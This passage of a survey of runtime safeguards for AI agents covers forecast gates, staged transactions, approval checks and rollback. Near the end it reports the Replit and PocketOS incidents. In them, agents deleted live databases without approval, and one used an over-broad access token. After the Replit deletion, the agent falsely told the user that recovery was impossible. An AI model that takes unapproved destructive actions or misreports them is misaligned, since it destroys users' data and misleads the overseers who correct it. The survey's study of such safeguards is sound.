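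The reversed forecast also changed the judgement, so risky actions appeared safe and safe ones risky. The high safety score came with almost no completed work, and an agent that does little has few chances to break a rule. In the same test, Gemini reached a perfect safety score of 100 with a completion score of 4.7. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a forecast works unless the agent also finishes its tasks. A comparison with a gate that blocked the same share of actions at random would have shown how much the choice of actions to block mattered.

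Removing the explanation, garbling it or replacing it with unrelated text raised GLM's safety score but lowered Gemini's.

With Qwen, the trial on a copy did no better than the forecast, even though it gave accurate information about each action. One reason may be that HarnessAudit mostly checks whether the agent stays within its permissions, while CAPER's tasks involved hidden damage to files, which a trial readily exposes. Accurate information about one action also doesn't prevent a violation later in the task.

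Some agents treated a favorable forecast as confirmation. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The forecast predicted no violation, so the agent filed the report, and the benchmark then recorded a breach of an access rule.

In a household task, the gate blocked an agent from pouring water near a live power strip and returned a suggestion to switch the strip off. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch. The strip was still on when the agent proposed pouring again, but the model's risk estimate was 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

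#### Why the results differ from SafePred's

Zhao and colleagues based their gate on SafePred's design but got much less consistent results. In SafePred's main tests, the agent ran on the older GPT-4o and the newer Qwen3-Max made the forecasts. Advice from a stronger model could improve both safety and task success. In their own main tests, Zhao and colleagues used the same model as agent and forecaster. When they gave Qwen forecasts from two other models, the gate still improved safety, but by only 2.7 and 3.7 points.

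The tasks also differed. On WASP, hostile text misled the unprotected agent so often that a guardrail had many errors to correct. SafePred's results are good evidence that forecasts help in that setting, but not that they will help an agent whose risks come mainly from subtle permissions or physical hazards.

### Agents that ignore or misuse forecasts

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) suggests that better forecasts may not be enough, because current agents don't use them well. Nine models could try out actions in a simulator before taking them, in four kinds of task including a sliding-box puzzle and robot manipulation. The simulator was an exact clone of the environment, so its forecasts were perfect.

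Average success still fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for the other two. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Other models rarely used the simulator. Success fell further when the researchers required a simulation before each action, and agents tended to do worse on tasks where they ran more simulations. Qian and colleagues found that agents often repeated actions or kept replanning without making progress.

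The tasks were mainly puzzles and navigation, the score measured success rather than safety, and newer models may use simulators better. But Zhao and colleagues saw similar reluctance ten months later. When forecasts were optional, their agents requested at least one in 25–47% of digital tasks and in at most 16% of household tasks, where GPT-5.6 Terra never requested one. Agents that consulted a forecast in digital tasks usually changed their next action, but they corrected an unsafe action in at most 20% of the recorded cases.

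This is a reason to give the forecast to a separate approver, as CAPER does, rather than let the agent decide when to request a forecast and how to interpret it.

### A forecast applies to one state

Even a perfect forecast describes only what a call would do in the system's state at the time of the forecast. That state can change before the call runs, which creates a time-of-check to time-of-use race. For example, a dry run of a call that deletes everything in a folder might list 412 old logs. If a colleague then saves a signed contract in the folder, the call deletes the contract too.

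A forecast that is correct for the state it was based on is sure to hold in the state where the call runs only if everything that affects the outcome, including any outside service the call uses, is the same in both. The call must also behave the same way each time.

Forecasting can make this problem worse. With SafePred, the average desktop task took 233 seconds instead of 79, and some of the extra time falls between when the agent reads the screen and when it acts on what it read.

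CAPER avoids running a local command twice, because the workspace produced by an approved trial becomes the agent's real workspace. For other calls, the service could include the facts behind the forecast among the premises it checks in commit-time authorization, and a change in those facts would require a new forecast.

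## Holding effects back until a whole task has been checked

CAPER keeps or discards the result of one command at a time, and it can't try out a message or a payment. A transaction keeps or discards the results of a whole task. In a database, it groups several operations so that either all of them take effect or none do. For an agent, the software stages each effect by holding it back or applying it to a private copy, then keeps or discards them all together before any becomes final. In the salary example, the software would check the confidential review, the summary and the recipients before anyone received the message.

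Cordon, published in June 2026, holds back every outward action it controls. Atomix, first published in February 2026, holds back only some actions and lets the agent carry out the others immediately, provided there is a way to cancel them later.

### A private copy and a queue

The main example in *Cordon* is an agent that has to diagnose an outage. One of the logs it reads contains an API key, a secret that gives access to another service. The agent summarizes the failures, writes a note on how to fix them and prepares a Slack message for the on-call team. Each of these calls is a normal part of the job, but together they carry information from a log with a secret into a message. Cordon handles the task as follows:

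1. The agent reads the log. Cordon gives the result an identifier and records that it contains a secret.
2. The agent summarizes the log, and Cordon records that the summary came from it.
3. The agent writes its note. Cordon saves the note in a private copy of the workspace, where the agent can read it but nobody else can.
4. The agent sends the Slack message. Cordon puts it in a queue with its destination, its contents and a record of the results that went into it.
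5. Cordon checks the whole task. The records lead from the secret through the summary to an outside destination. If the agent has no authority to send such information there, Cordon discards both the note and the message.

The summary counts as derived from a secret even if the key doesn't appear in it. This rule catches a secret that the agent has reworded or encoded, but it can also stop a harmless summary, much as ChainCaps can block a message about lunch. Cordon can therefore ask a person to approve the message. The approval applies only to that message and destination, and only for a limited time.

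The condition for accepting a task *T* at time *t* is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

*C*ₜ is the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the system's policy. *E* is the set of outward effects, *W* the local writes and *D* the local deletions. Cordon may commit only if the task as a whole is valid under the current constraints, every outward effect is still in the queue, and Cordon can still reverse every local change.

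Before committing, Cordon saves a list of the staged changes and waiting effects. It then applies the local changes together and releases the outward effects separately. If the program crashes in between, Cordon can use the list to finish applying the local changes or roll them back. It does not resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

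### How Cordon performed on risky tasks

The test suite has 45 tasks, which combine nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as writing to a sensitive file or sending out information derived from a secret. The plain agent carried out the risky effect in all 45. Cordon stopped it in every task, while adapters modelled on the existing defences stopped it in time in 14, detected it only afterwards in five and missed it in 26.

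In one of these tasks, the agent is investigating a fault in a checkout page when it runs a routine-looking helper command that adds data to a configuration file for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. The request doesn't mention that file. The private copy helps because the command has already made the change there, so Cordon doesn't have to predict it.

The comparison with other defences is weaker evidence. Cordon's developers built the suite around the failures that Cordon is meant to catch, and they tested adapters given the kind of information each defence has, not the commercial products. Each adapter faced only the five tasks in its own category, so 14 out of 45 isn't the score of any single defence, or of several working together as a company would normally use them. Cordon's own rules define what counts as a violation, so its perfect score mainly shows that it could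 observe the relevant effects and apply those rules.

Cordon did little harm to the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. On a subset of τ-bench, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, it scored 100% both with and without Cordon. These scores don't measure how many approvals a user would have to give.

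#### Why the paper has both faster and slower times

*Cordon* reports that staging made the risky tasks 24.6–27.9% faster, but that figure excludes the time spent waiting for approvals, which the table includes.

| Mode | Average time per task | Change from plain agent | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 25.55 seconds | | 0 |
| Cordon, requests approved | 31.35 seconds | +22.7% | 45 |
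| Cordon, mixed answers | 31.12 seconds | +21.8% | 40 |
| Cordon, requests rejected | 23.64 seconds | −7.5% | 36 |

The two sets of figures are consistent. Taking 24.6–27.9% off the plain agent's 25.55 seconds leaves about 18 or 19 seconds, so approvals added around 12 seconds per task in the approved and mixed modes, and four or five seconds when the requests were rejected. In an office, the wait would depend on how quickly someone answered.

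The largest time savings came from tasks in which Cordon ended the run early, while the plain agent went on through a long series of unsafe steps. A harmless task has no such steps to skip, so the savings don't mean that staging speeds up ordinary work, even when approval waits are excluded. Cordon's own work took up 22–23% of the measured time, excluding approvals. If it took as long on a harmless task, that task would take about 30% longer than without Cordon.

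#### Fast rollback, slower preparation

In 15 trials of five scripted failures, Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back a failed attempt. The whole sequence, from the failed step to a check that work could continue, took 179 milliseconds. Ordinary git commands took 100–111 milliseconds for the whole sequence, but two of the three git methods typically left 73 differences in the files, and the third failed to restore file permissions in one scenario. With Cordon, work could continue in all 15 trials.

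Cordon can roll back quickly because it copies the workspace before running a command. Copying takes longer for larger projects. To save time, Cordon leaves out folders such as `.git` and `node_modules`, so a change there might not appear among the staged changes it checks.

### Comparing the staged result with the approval

Cordon tests staged changes against general rules. EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions*, compares them with the exact result that the application approved. In one example, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database also has a trigger, a rule that runs automatically when a record changes, and this trigger adds a notification. The approved changes *A* and the actual changes *E* are

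*A* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

*E* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification}

EffectMatch runs the command inside a database transaction, which it keeps open while it compares *E* with *A*. Because they differ, it rolls back both changes, and the invoice stays pending even though the command reported success. This check is stricter than the coverage condition for approval records, because EffectMatch also rejects a result if an approved change is missing or if it can't confirm that it has observed every relevant change.

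The researchers tested this on 12 tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, and in some runs they omitted, repeated, altered or added changes. EffectMatch rejected all 117 incorrect results and accepted all 36 normal runs. A conventional method that discards the private copy only when a tool reports an error accepted all 117 incorrect results because no tool had reported one. The conventional method rejected 12 runs in which a repeated write had done no damage, while EffectMatch accepted them.

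For these tasks, the researchers worked out the correct result in advance from the request, the original data and the business rules. That is feasible for an invoice payment, but nobody could specify the correct note for the outage before the agent found the fault, so a system would need general rules like Cordon's. Holding a transaction open also affects other users of the database, because EffectMatch locks the relevant tables until it decides.

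### Atomix: sorting effects by whether they can wait

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats effects differently depending on whether the system can reverse them and whether it can delay them. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, a small program that specifies the tool's class and the resources it uses.

| Class | Example | When the agent makes the call | If the task commits | If the task is abandoned |
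|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | The tool runs at once | The effect stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable | Write to a local file | The agent gets a placeholder reply | Atomix applies the change | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email | The agent gets a placeholder reply | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

Suppose an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then tries to email the traveller a confirmation. The reservations run immediately and return real confirmations, which the agent can use in later steps. Atomix holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email, so the traveller never receives a confirmation for a cancelled trip.

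The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and it can see the reservation before the agent has finished the task. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this early visibility because it lets Atomix work with existing booking services. Cordon would keep the reservations in its queue too, which prevents an unwanted booking but leaves the agent without confirmations.

#### When the email may leave

The agent may finish its own steps while another agent is still changing the same hotel reservation. Atomix therefore gives work a logical time, a number that fixes its place in an order. Once an agent has made its last call for a task, the coordinating software seals the transaction so no more reads or effects can join it.

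Let *R*(*T*) be the set of resources that transaction *T* has read or may change, and *e*(*T*) the highest logical time among those reads and effects. Each resource *r* has a frontier, a number that the coordinating software raises as earlier work on that resource finishes. Atomix can commit the transaction only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*)

All earlier work must have finished on every resource the task touched. A resource's frontier may reach a given number only when every transaction with a lower number on that resource has committed or been abandoned. The condition covers only lower numbers so that a transaction never has to wait for itself.

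Suppose the trip is numbered 12 and another agent's unfinished change to the hotel reservation is numbered 9. The hotel's frontier can't go above 9, so the email has to wait even if the frontiers for the flight, the car and the mailbox have all reached 12. When the other agent finishes, the hotel's frontier can rise to 12 too. Changes to unrelated hotels don't delay the email.

The other agent may have changed the dates that the email confirms, so besides waiting, Atomix compares version numbers and restarts the transaction if something it read has changed. In tests where four agents worked on the same orders, Atomix committed no conflicting changes. Without the version check, it committed an average of 4.9 per run. A lock that each agent held for its whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but the agents spent an average of 112 milliseconds waiting. Even when the four agents worked on different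 orders, they waited 45 milliseconds with the lock, while with Atomix they didn't wait at all.

### How Atomix coped with failures

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on shopping tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They made a share of the tool calls fail and counted a run as a clean success only if the agent completed the task without leftover or duplicate effects.

| Method | No faults, 10 runs | 10% fault rate, 30 runs | 30% fault rate, 30 runs |
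|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Six other methods | 50–60% | 23–40% | 0–7% |

Checkpoint replay restores a saved state of the workflow and reruns the steps. At the 30% fault rate, checkpoint replay succeeded in 16 runs and Atomix in 17. In a larger comparison with 114 runs each and a 10% fault rate, checkpoint replay succeeded in 54% and Atomix in 59%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

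Atomix's large advantage over the other methods depends on the kind of fault. It helped most when a tool had carried out an action but its reply got lost. When the only fault was that some requests arrived twice, the agent succeeded in 73% of runs with no transaction system and 67% with Atomix. When faults came in bursts of three, it succeeded in 67% of runs with Atomix and 60% without a transaction system. The 30% fault rate is a stress test, not an estimate of how often tools fail in practice. The researchers also built their own versions of the other methods for the same test program, rather than using complete commercial systems.

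A separate test checked whether Atomix would send messages from abandoned transactions. It covered five reasons for abandoning a transaction, including a failed tool, outdated information and a timeout, with 100 trials for each. Atomix released none of these 500 messages. It released all 500 messages in a matching set of valid transactions, so it wasn't simply blocking everything.

Atomix released none of the 500 invalid messages. Two other methods also released none, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Checkpoint replay released 200, because running a step again can send its message again. A method that relied on cancelling effects afterwards released 400.

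### Why an orderly release can still lack permission

A transaction can finish in the right order and still do something forbidden. Atomix relies on an optional check, supplied by the developer, to catch this. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid transactions without the check and none with it.

Santos-Grueiro tested permission separately by having Atomix publish content under five conditions, each through two release routes, for a total of ten attempts. Every transaction started with a valid approval. In one set-up, the software checked only the state of the resource. In the other, CommitGate also checked the approval before the release, and the database checked it again as part of the write.

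| What happened to the approval | Resource checks only | With the approval check |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed valid | 2 authorized publications | 2 authorized publications |
| It expired | 2 unauthorized publications | 2 refusals |
| Its owner withdrew it before CommitGate's check | 2 unauthorized publications | 2 refusals |
| Its owner withdrew it after CommitGate's check | 2 unauthorized publications | 2 refusals by the database |
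| Another valid approval remained | 2 authorized publications | 2 authorized publications |

All ten publications in the first set-up met Atomix's conditions for release, but six were unauthorized. This shows that finishing earlier work on a resource doesn't renew an approval. Six in ten isn't a failure rate for Atomix, since Santos-Grueiro chose the test conditions and left out the approval check on purpose.

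After a late withdrawal, only the database's check could still stop the publication, as in the earlier tests of commit-time authorization. In 12 further cases, a simpler approval check on the same database gave the same results as CommitGate, so the protection doesn't depend on that program.

### Using a model's confidence as the check

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) uses the term for smaller units of work. It proposes dividing a data-analysis task into cycles in which an agent explores the data, runs some code and validates the result. If validation succeeds, the software adds the result to the workspace and the agent's memory. If it fails, the software leaves the attempt out of both and the agent tries again, up to two more times.

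Part of the validation measures whether the evidence supports the agent's code. A small language model calculates its confidence in a piece of text *y* with *n* tokens, given a context *c*:

conf(*y* | *c*) = exp((1/*n*) Σ log p(*yᵢ* | *c*, *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁))

Confidence in the code is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is about 0.71. The software compares this confidence with and without the notes from the exploration. If the notes barely change it, the code may rest on a guess, and the agent has to try again. An execution error or a critical review by a language model can also trigger a new attempt.

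On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, this system scored 74.6% and Claude Code 64.0% when both used the same Qwen model. With GLM-5.2, a stronger model, the scores were 77.4% and 74.2%, and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. Keeping failed attempts out of the workspace and memory seems to have been important, so a private copy can improve an agent's work as well as protect the user's files. When Sun and colleagues removed that separation in one of the six subject areas, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3%.

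But the experiments only used tasks that required answers from data files, where throwing away a failed attempt does no harm. They didn't test messages or payments, although the proposal's definition of a transaction includes outward actions. Confidence in a result also doesn't establish that the agent is allowed to act on it. For example, the evidence might fully support a salary summary that the agent has no right to send. Cordon's records of where information came from, or a check of the approval, would address that problem more directly.

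### What staging costs

#### Placeholder replies

An agent that receives a placeholder has to continue without knowing the real result. This is fine for a confirmation email at the end of a task, but if the next step needs a payment receipt or a customer's answer, the agent can't take that step until the system releases the effect. The agent may also tell the user that the email has gone out when Atomix could still discard it, so the final message to the user should wait until the transaction has committed.

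In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) give negotiation as a case where full staging isn't possible, because the agent has to send an offer to learn how the other side will respond. They also describe an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent can cancel the hotel, but not the non-refundable flight. If the services offered price quotes or temporary holds, the agent could check the total before buying anything.

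#### Tools outside the system

A transaction includes only the effects that pass through it. Cordon runs local commands in its private copy and blocks their network access by default. If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon either rejects the call or records that those effects are outside its control. Atomix covers only calls that go through its adapters, so it too depends on complete mediation.

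#### Wrong classifications

Atomix also relies on each adapter to classify its tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out. In another test, adapters that listed too few resources led to conflicts in 66 of 200 trials. Listing too many can make agents wait unnecessarily but caused no conflicts, so the broader list is the safer choice when a developer is unsure. Adapters take little work to write (the 20 in the prototype total only 331 lines of code), but each one needs careful review.

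MCP has four optional labels for tools, which cover whether a tool only reads data, may destroy data, is safe to call repeatedly, and interacts with the outside world. None of them describes how to hold an effect back or cancel it. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 MCP tools on public servers and found that only 12.9% had a usable label for whether they were destructive, and 3.1% were labelled destructive. One publisher supplied 45% of all the tools, but excluding it hardly changes these two percentages. A developer who wants to stage effects therefore has to find out how each tool behaves and record that separately.

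The coordinating software has to be correct too. In one test, it raised the frontier before earlier work had finished, and Atomix committed transactions in the wrong order in all 200 trials. When it never raised the frontier, Atomix committed nothing. Failing to raise it is safer, but one stuck agent could hold up everyone who needs the same resource.

#### Several effects that must succeed together

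Holding effects back doesn't guarantee that they will all succeed when they are released. Suppose a task ends with a payment to a supplier and an email confirming it. Atomix releases irreversible effects one after another. If it sends the email first and the payment then keeps failing, the supplier has received a false confirmation that Atomix can't retract.

Trofimov and Novikov argue that no software above the tools can solve this in general. The payment service and the mail service would both have to take part in a commit protocol, in which each prepares its action, then carries it out or drops it according to a shared decision. Ordinary mail servers and most web services don't support such a protocol. When a release keeps failing, Atomix stops and records which effects took place and which did not, so that someone can deal with the partial result.

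## Undoing effects, and what cannot be undone

Repairing a partial result often means undoing effects that have already taken place. Software makers use the word "rollback" for three kinds of repair.

| Kind of rollback | Example | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the agent's memory | The conversation returns to the point before a payment | The payment itself, and often the files |
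| Restoring files or a database | A deleted table comes back from a saved copy | Sent messages, payments, and anything people did in the meantime |
| Compensating for an outside effect | A refund follows a mistaken charge | The original charge and its consequences |

Restoring memory or files can bring back an exact earlier state, but only if someone saved a copy beforehand. Cordon's rollback works this way and takes milliseconds. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one.

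Products that offer "rollback" restore different things. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's state at one moment. LangGraph saves the progress of the workflow but not the files. Cline, a coding agent, lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B saves a whole sandbox, including its running programs. None of them restores a mailbox or a bank account. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability".

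### Compensation and the saga

Compensation was first an answer to a database problem. A transaction that runs for a long time holds on to data that shorter ones need, so they have to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, and letting other work run between them. Each step *T* has a compensating transaction *C*. If the saga can't continue after step *j*, the database runs the compensations, normally in reverse order:

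*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *Tⱼ*, *Cⱼ*, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The database guarantees that either all the steps succeed or the compensations run. But other users can see the result of each step as soon as it finishes, which may be long before the saga ends.

A refund shows why this isn't reversal. Suppose an agent wrongly charges €300 to an account that holds €1,000. The next day, the bank refuses a rent payment of €900 because only €700 is left. The agent then refunds the €300. Write *s* for the original state, *a* for the charge, *b* for the bank's attempt to pay the rent and *c* for the refund. A true reversal would satisfy

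*c*(*b*(*a*(*s*))) = *b*(*s*)

On the right, where the charge never happened, the rent is paid and the account holds €100. On the left, the account holds €1,000, but the tenant owes rent and perhaps a late fee. The refund returned the correct amount, but too late to change what the bank had done.

A second email cannot always undo the effects of the first. If an agent sends a salary summary to the whole department, a follow-up can ask people to delete it, but they have already read it. A correction works better for an invitation with the wrong date, provided it arrives before anyone travels. Both cases involve the same tool and the same compensating action, so an adapter that lists "send a correction" as the way to undo an email will sometimes be badly wrong.

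A compensation is itself a tool call, so it can fail or have uncovered effects. Approval for a charge doesn't necessarily cover its refund.

### Agents that undo their own work

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies the saga to groups of agents by pairing each operation with a compensating transaction. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes these transactions when the system plans the work. After a failure, the system runs them in reverse order. This saves developers from writing an undo routine for every tool, but the repair then depends on a model's interpretation of what each tool does, and that same interpretation may have caused the error.

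STRATUS relies less on the model's judgement. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. One agent makes the repairs, and another undoes the ones that don't work:

1. The repair agent records the state of the system and runs a plan of at most 20 commands. No other agent may make changes during this time.
2. The software puts each change on a stack, together with the earlier state of the object it affected.
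3. When the plan ends, the software compares the severity of the fault with its severity at the start.
4. If the fault is no worse, the changes stay. If it is worse or the system has crashed, the undo agent works back through the stack and restores each object.

The severity of a state *s* is a weighted count of three kinds of trouble:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

*A* is the set of active alerts, *V* the set of broken service commitments and *L* the set of unhealthy machines. In one example, a fault has a severity of 15. The repair agent installs a faulty version of a program, and the severity rises to 24 and then 30. The undo agent restores the earlier version, which brings the severity back to 15.

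STRATUS rejects any action it cannot undo. It can also replace an action with a reversible one, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the severity between plans never exceeds its starting value. On two benchmarks of cloud repairs, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. The researchers attribute much of its success on hard problems to being able to undo a failed repair and try another.

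The proof does not count the severity of 30 in the middle of the plan because no other agent acts on it, but customers of a live service would still notice. The severity score also counts only problems that the monitoring can detect. If a repair deleted the second team's audit records without setting off an alert, the score would stay the same and STRATUS would keep the change. The proof also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside services, which may need more elaborate compensation.

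### How long an action can be undone

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a command line that turns ordinary language into code and lets the user undo the results much later. Cordon works in a private copy, whereas NaSh would change the real files and store the old versions. Other programs could use the new files immediately, and the user could still restore the old ones weeks later, as long as the disk had room to keep them. That condition is awkward for the agent that deletes old logs to free disk space, because the space stays occupied until the user gives up the ability to undo.

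A late undo can conflict with newer work. If a colleague has edited a file since the agent changed it, restoring the old version would erase that edit. NaSh could detect this by comparing version numbers. It would be harder to detect that a newly installed program depends on a library the user is about to remove, since the two may share no files.

Gyawali and colleagues suggest that outside services include an "undo context" in every reply, stating whether the caller can undo the action, until when, under what conditions, and how to request it. For example, a cloud provider might be able to shut down a new server but not refund its cost. A service that calls other services would combine their undo contexts. If an agent books a trip through a travel service, and the airline allows cancellation for 24 hours and the hotel for 72, the travel service would report that the whole trip can be undone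 for 24 hours.

This would give the agent and the approver information that the current MCP labels lack. A system like Atomix could use the deadline to decide whether to make a reservation now or hold it back. But the undo context is still a proposal, and it would require each service's developers to write and maintain an undo routine. It also describes only what the service can do. For example, a mail provider that lets users recall a message for 30 seconds doesn't know whether someone has already read it.

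### Two deleted databases

Two well-documented cases show how much recovery depends on arrangements made before the mistake.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which also hosts its users' applications. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Nobody had approved the deletion. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. But the freeze and that rule were instructions to the model, and no control outside the model stopped the deletion.

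The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, a rollback covered database changes as well as the agent's conversation. This was possible because the application and its database both ran on Replit. The documentation also warned that a rollback discards every change made after the checkpoint, including those the user wants to keep. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, which would have kept an agent working on a test version away from the real records.

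The other case, in April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its attached backups with one request to the hosting company Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated task and decided that the deletion would help. It found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the user's whole Railway account, far more access than the task required. Railway's service checked that the token was valid and carried out the deletion, which, again, nobody had approved.

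The method of deletion mattered as much as the token. When a customer deleted a database through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before removing the data, and the customer could cancel during that time. When a program sent the same instruction directly, Railway deleted the data at once. The agent used the direct route, so the commit point was immediate and there was no time to cancel. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct instructions and to backups.

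PocketOS was first told that the data was unrecoverable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), but Railway then restored it, apparently in full. PocketOS's founder and Railway's chief executive both confirmed in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) that the restoration took 30 minutes once the founder had reached the chief executive. Railway keeps disaster backups at another location, even for customers who set up none of their own. The attached backups had only looked unavailable because the deletion also hid them from the customer.

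In both cases, the first report that the data was gone for good was wrong, so it makes sense to check with the provider before believing an agent or rebuilding anything. Both companies were also lucky that they lost databases, which are easy to restore if a copy exists. Restoring the data still doesn't give the car rental businesses back the 30 hours they lost. One drawback of delayed deletion is that it keeps data that someone may have had good reason to erase. It also can't reverse a payment or unsend a message.

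### When the agent goes back and the world does not

Restoring a checkpoint can also create new effects. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $500 and a later step crashes. The software restores the checkpoint from just before the payment. The agent no longer has a record of the payment, so it pays again.

Programmers usually guard against repeated requests with an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a repeat and act on it only once. This works if the repeat carries the same label. An ordinary program that restarts can send the same request, but a language model writes the request again from scratch. Even with the model's randomness turned off, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. If the model also makes up the label, the bank receives a different label and treats the repeated payment as a new one.

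Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with Claude Code, the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that rejected repeated labels. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The test shows that the restores caused the duplicates, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers arranged for every restore to come after a payment. They also found reports of repeated calls or similar problems in 12 agent products, none of which guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

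A restore can also make a used approval usable again, as Kodathala and colleagues found in their audit. In two trials by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only an approval's signature accepted it a second time after a restore. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse. CommitGate's single-use reservations follow the same principle.

#### A log that survives the restore

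Zheng and colleagues propose a program, also called ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and keeps a log of irreversible calls. The log isn't part of the checkpoint, so a restore doesn't erase it. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log:

- If the call means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the earlier result without running the call again.
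- If the call differs in substance, for example because it names another recipient, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier call. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch of work.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

ACRFence's comparison ignores details such as labels and timestamps but includes the amount and the recipient. That is sensible for a single payment, but a task may include two invoices from the same supplier for the same amount. If the crash came between the two payments, ACRFence could treat the second as a repeat of the first and never send it. Zheng and colleagues haven't built or tested the program, and they note that the model making the comparison could make mistakes or be deceived. A simpler protection would be for the software, not the model, to create one label for each approval and store it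 outside the checkpoint. The bank could then recognize a repeated payment by its label, even if the model worded the request differently.

#### Five ways a restore can go wrong

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues describe five failures, including duplicate payments. To see how often each could occur, they ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five products (1,735 runs). In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and examined the result.

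| Failure | Example | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits part of the agent's own state | The agent remembers that a file passed inspection, but the file has reverted to an uninspected version | 1,166 (67%) |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The conversation says the tests passed, but the files date from before the repair | 489 (28%) |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes someone who has left the company | 198 (11%) |
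| The repeated steps turn out differently | A random selection of tests misses the fault it found the first time | 1,174 (68%) |
| An outside effect remains, but its record is gone | The agent requests a second access key, and nobody knows that the first is still active | 40 (2%) |

The high figures include any difference that could change the outcome of the task, which is a broad standard, and one run could show several failures. They therefore don't mean that two-thirds of restores cause damage. The figure for outside effects is low because most of the tasks took place in local files, databases or simulations, so few had an outside effect to lose track of. An agent that sends invoices all day would run a far greater risk of losing track of one.

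E2B, which saves the whole sandbox at one moment, had none of the first two kinds of failure. It still had the other three, because its checkpoint doesn't include the outside world. The first two kinds are also a form of check-to-use race, in which a restore moves the file back to an earlier version after the check. A premise containing the file's fingerprint, as in commit-time authorization, would expose the mismatch.

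Software that acts and saves a checkpoint in separate steps can fail in either order. If it makes a payment first and crashes before saving the checkpoint, there is no record of the payment and the agent pays again. If it first saves a checkpoint marked "paid" and then crashes, the supplier gets nothing. Wu, Li and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to resources, causing a crash between the two steps each time. Acting first failed in 90 workflows and recording first failed in 93. Every run included a crash at the worst moment, so these aren't everyday failure rates. To prevent such failures, the service being called has to recognize repeated requests, take part in a transaction or keep a lasting record that the agent can check.

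#### Asking the service what happened

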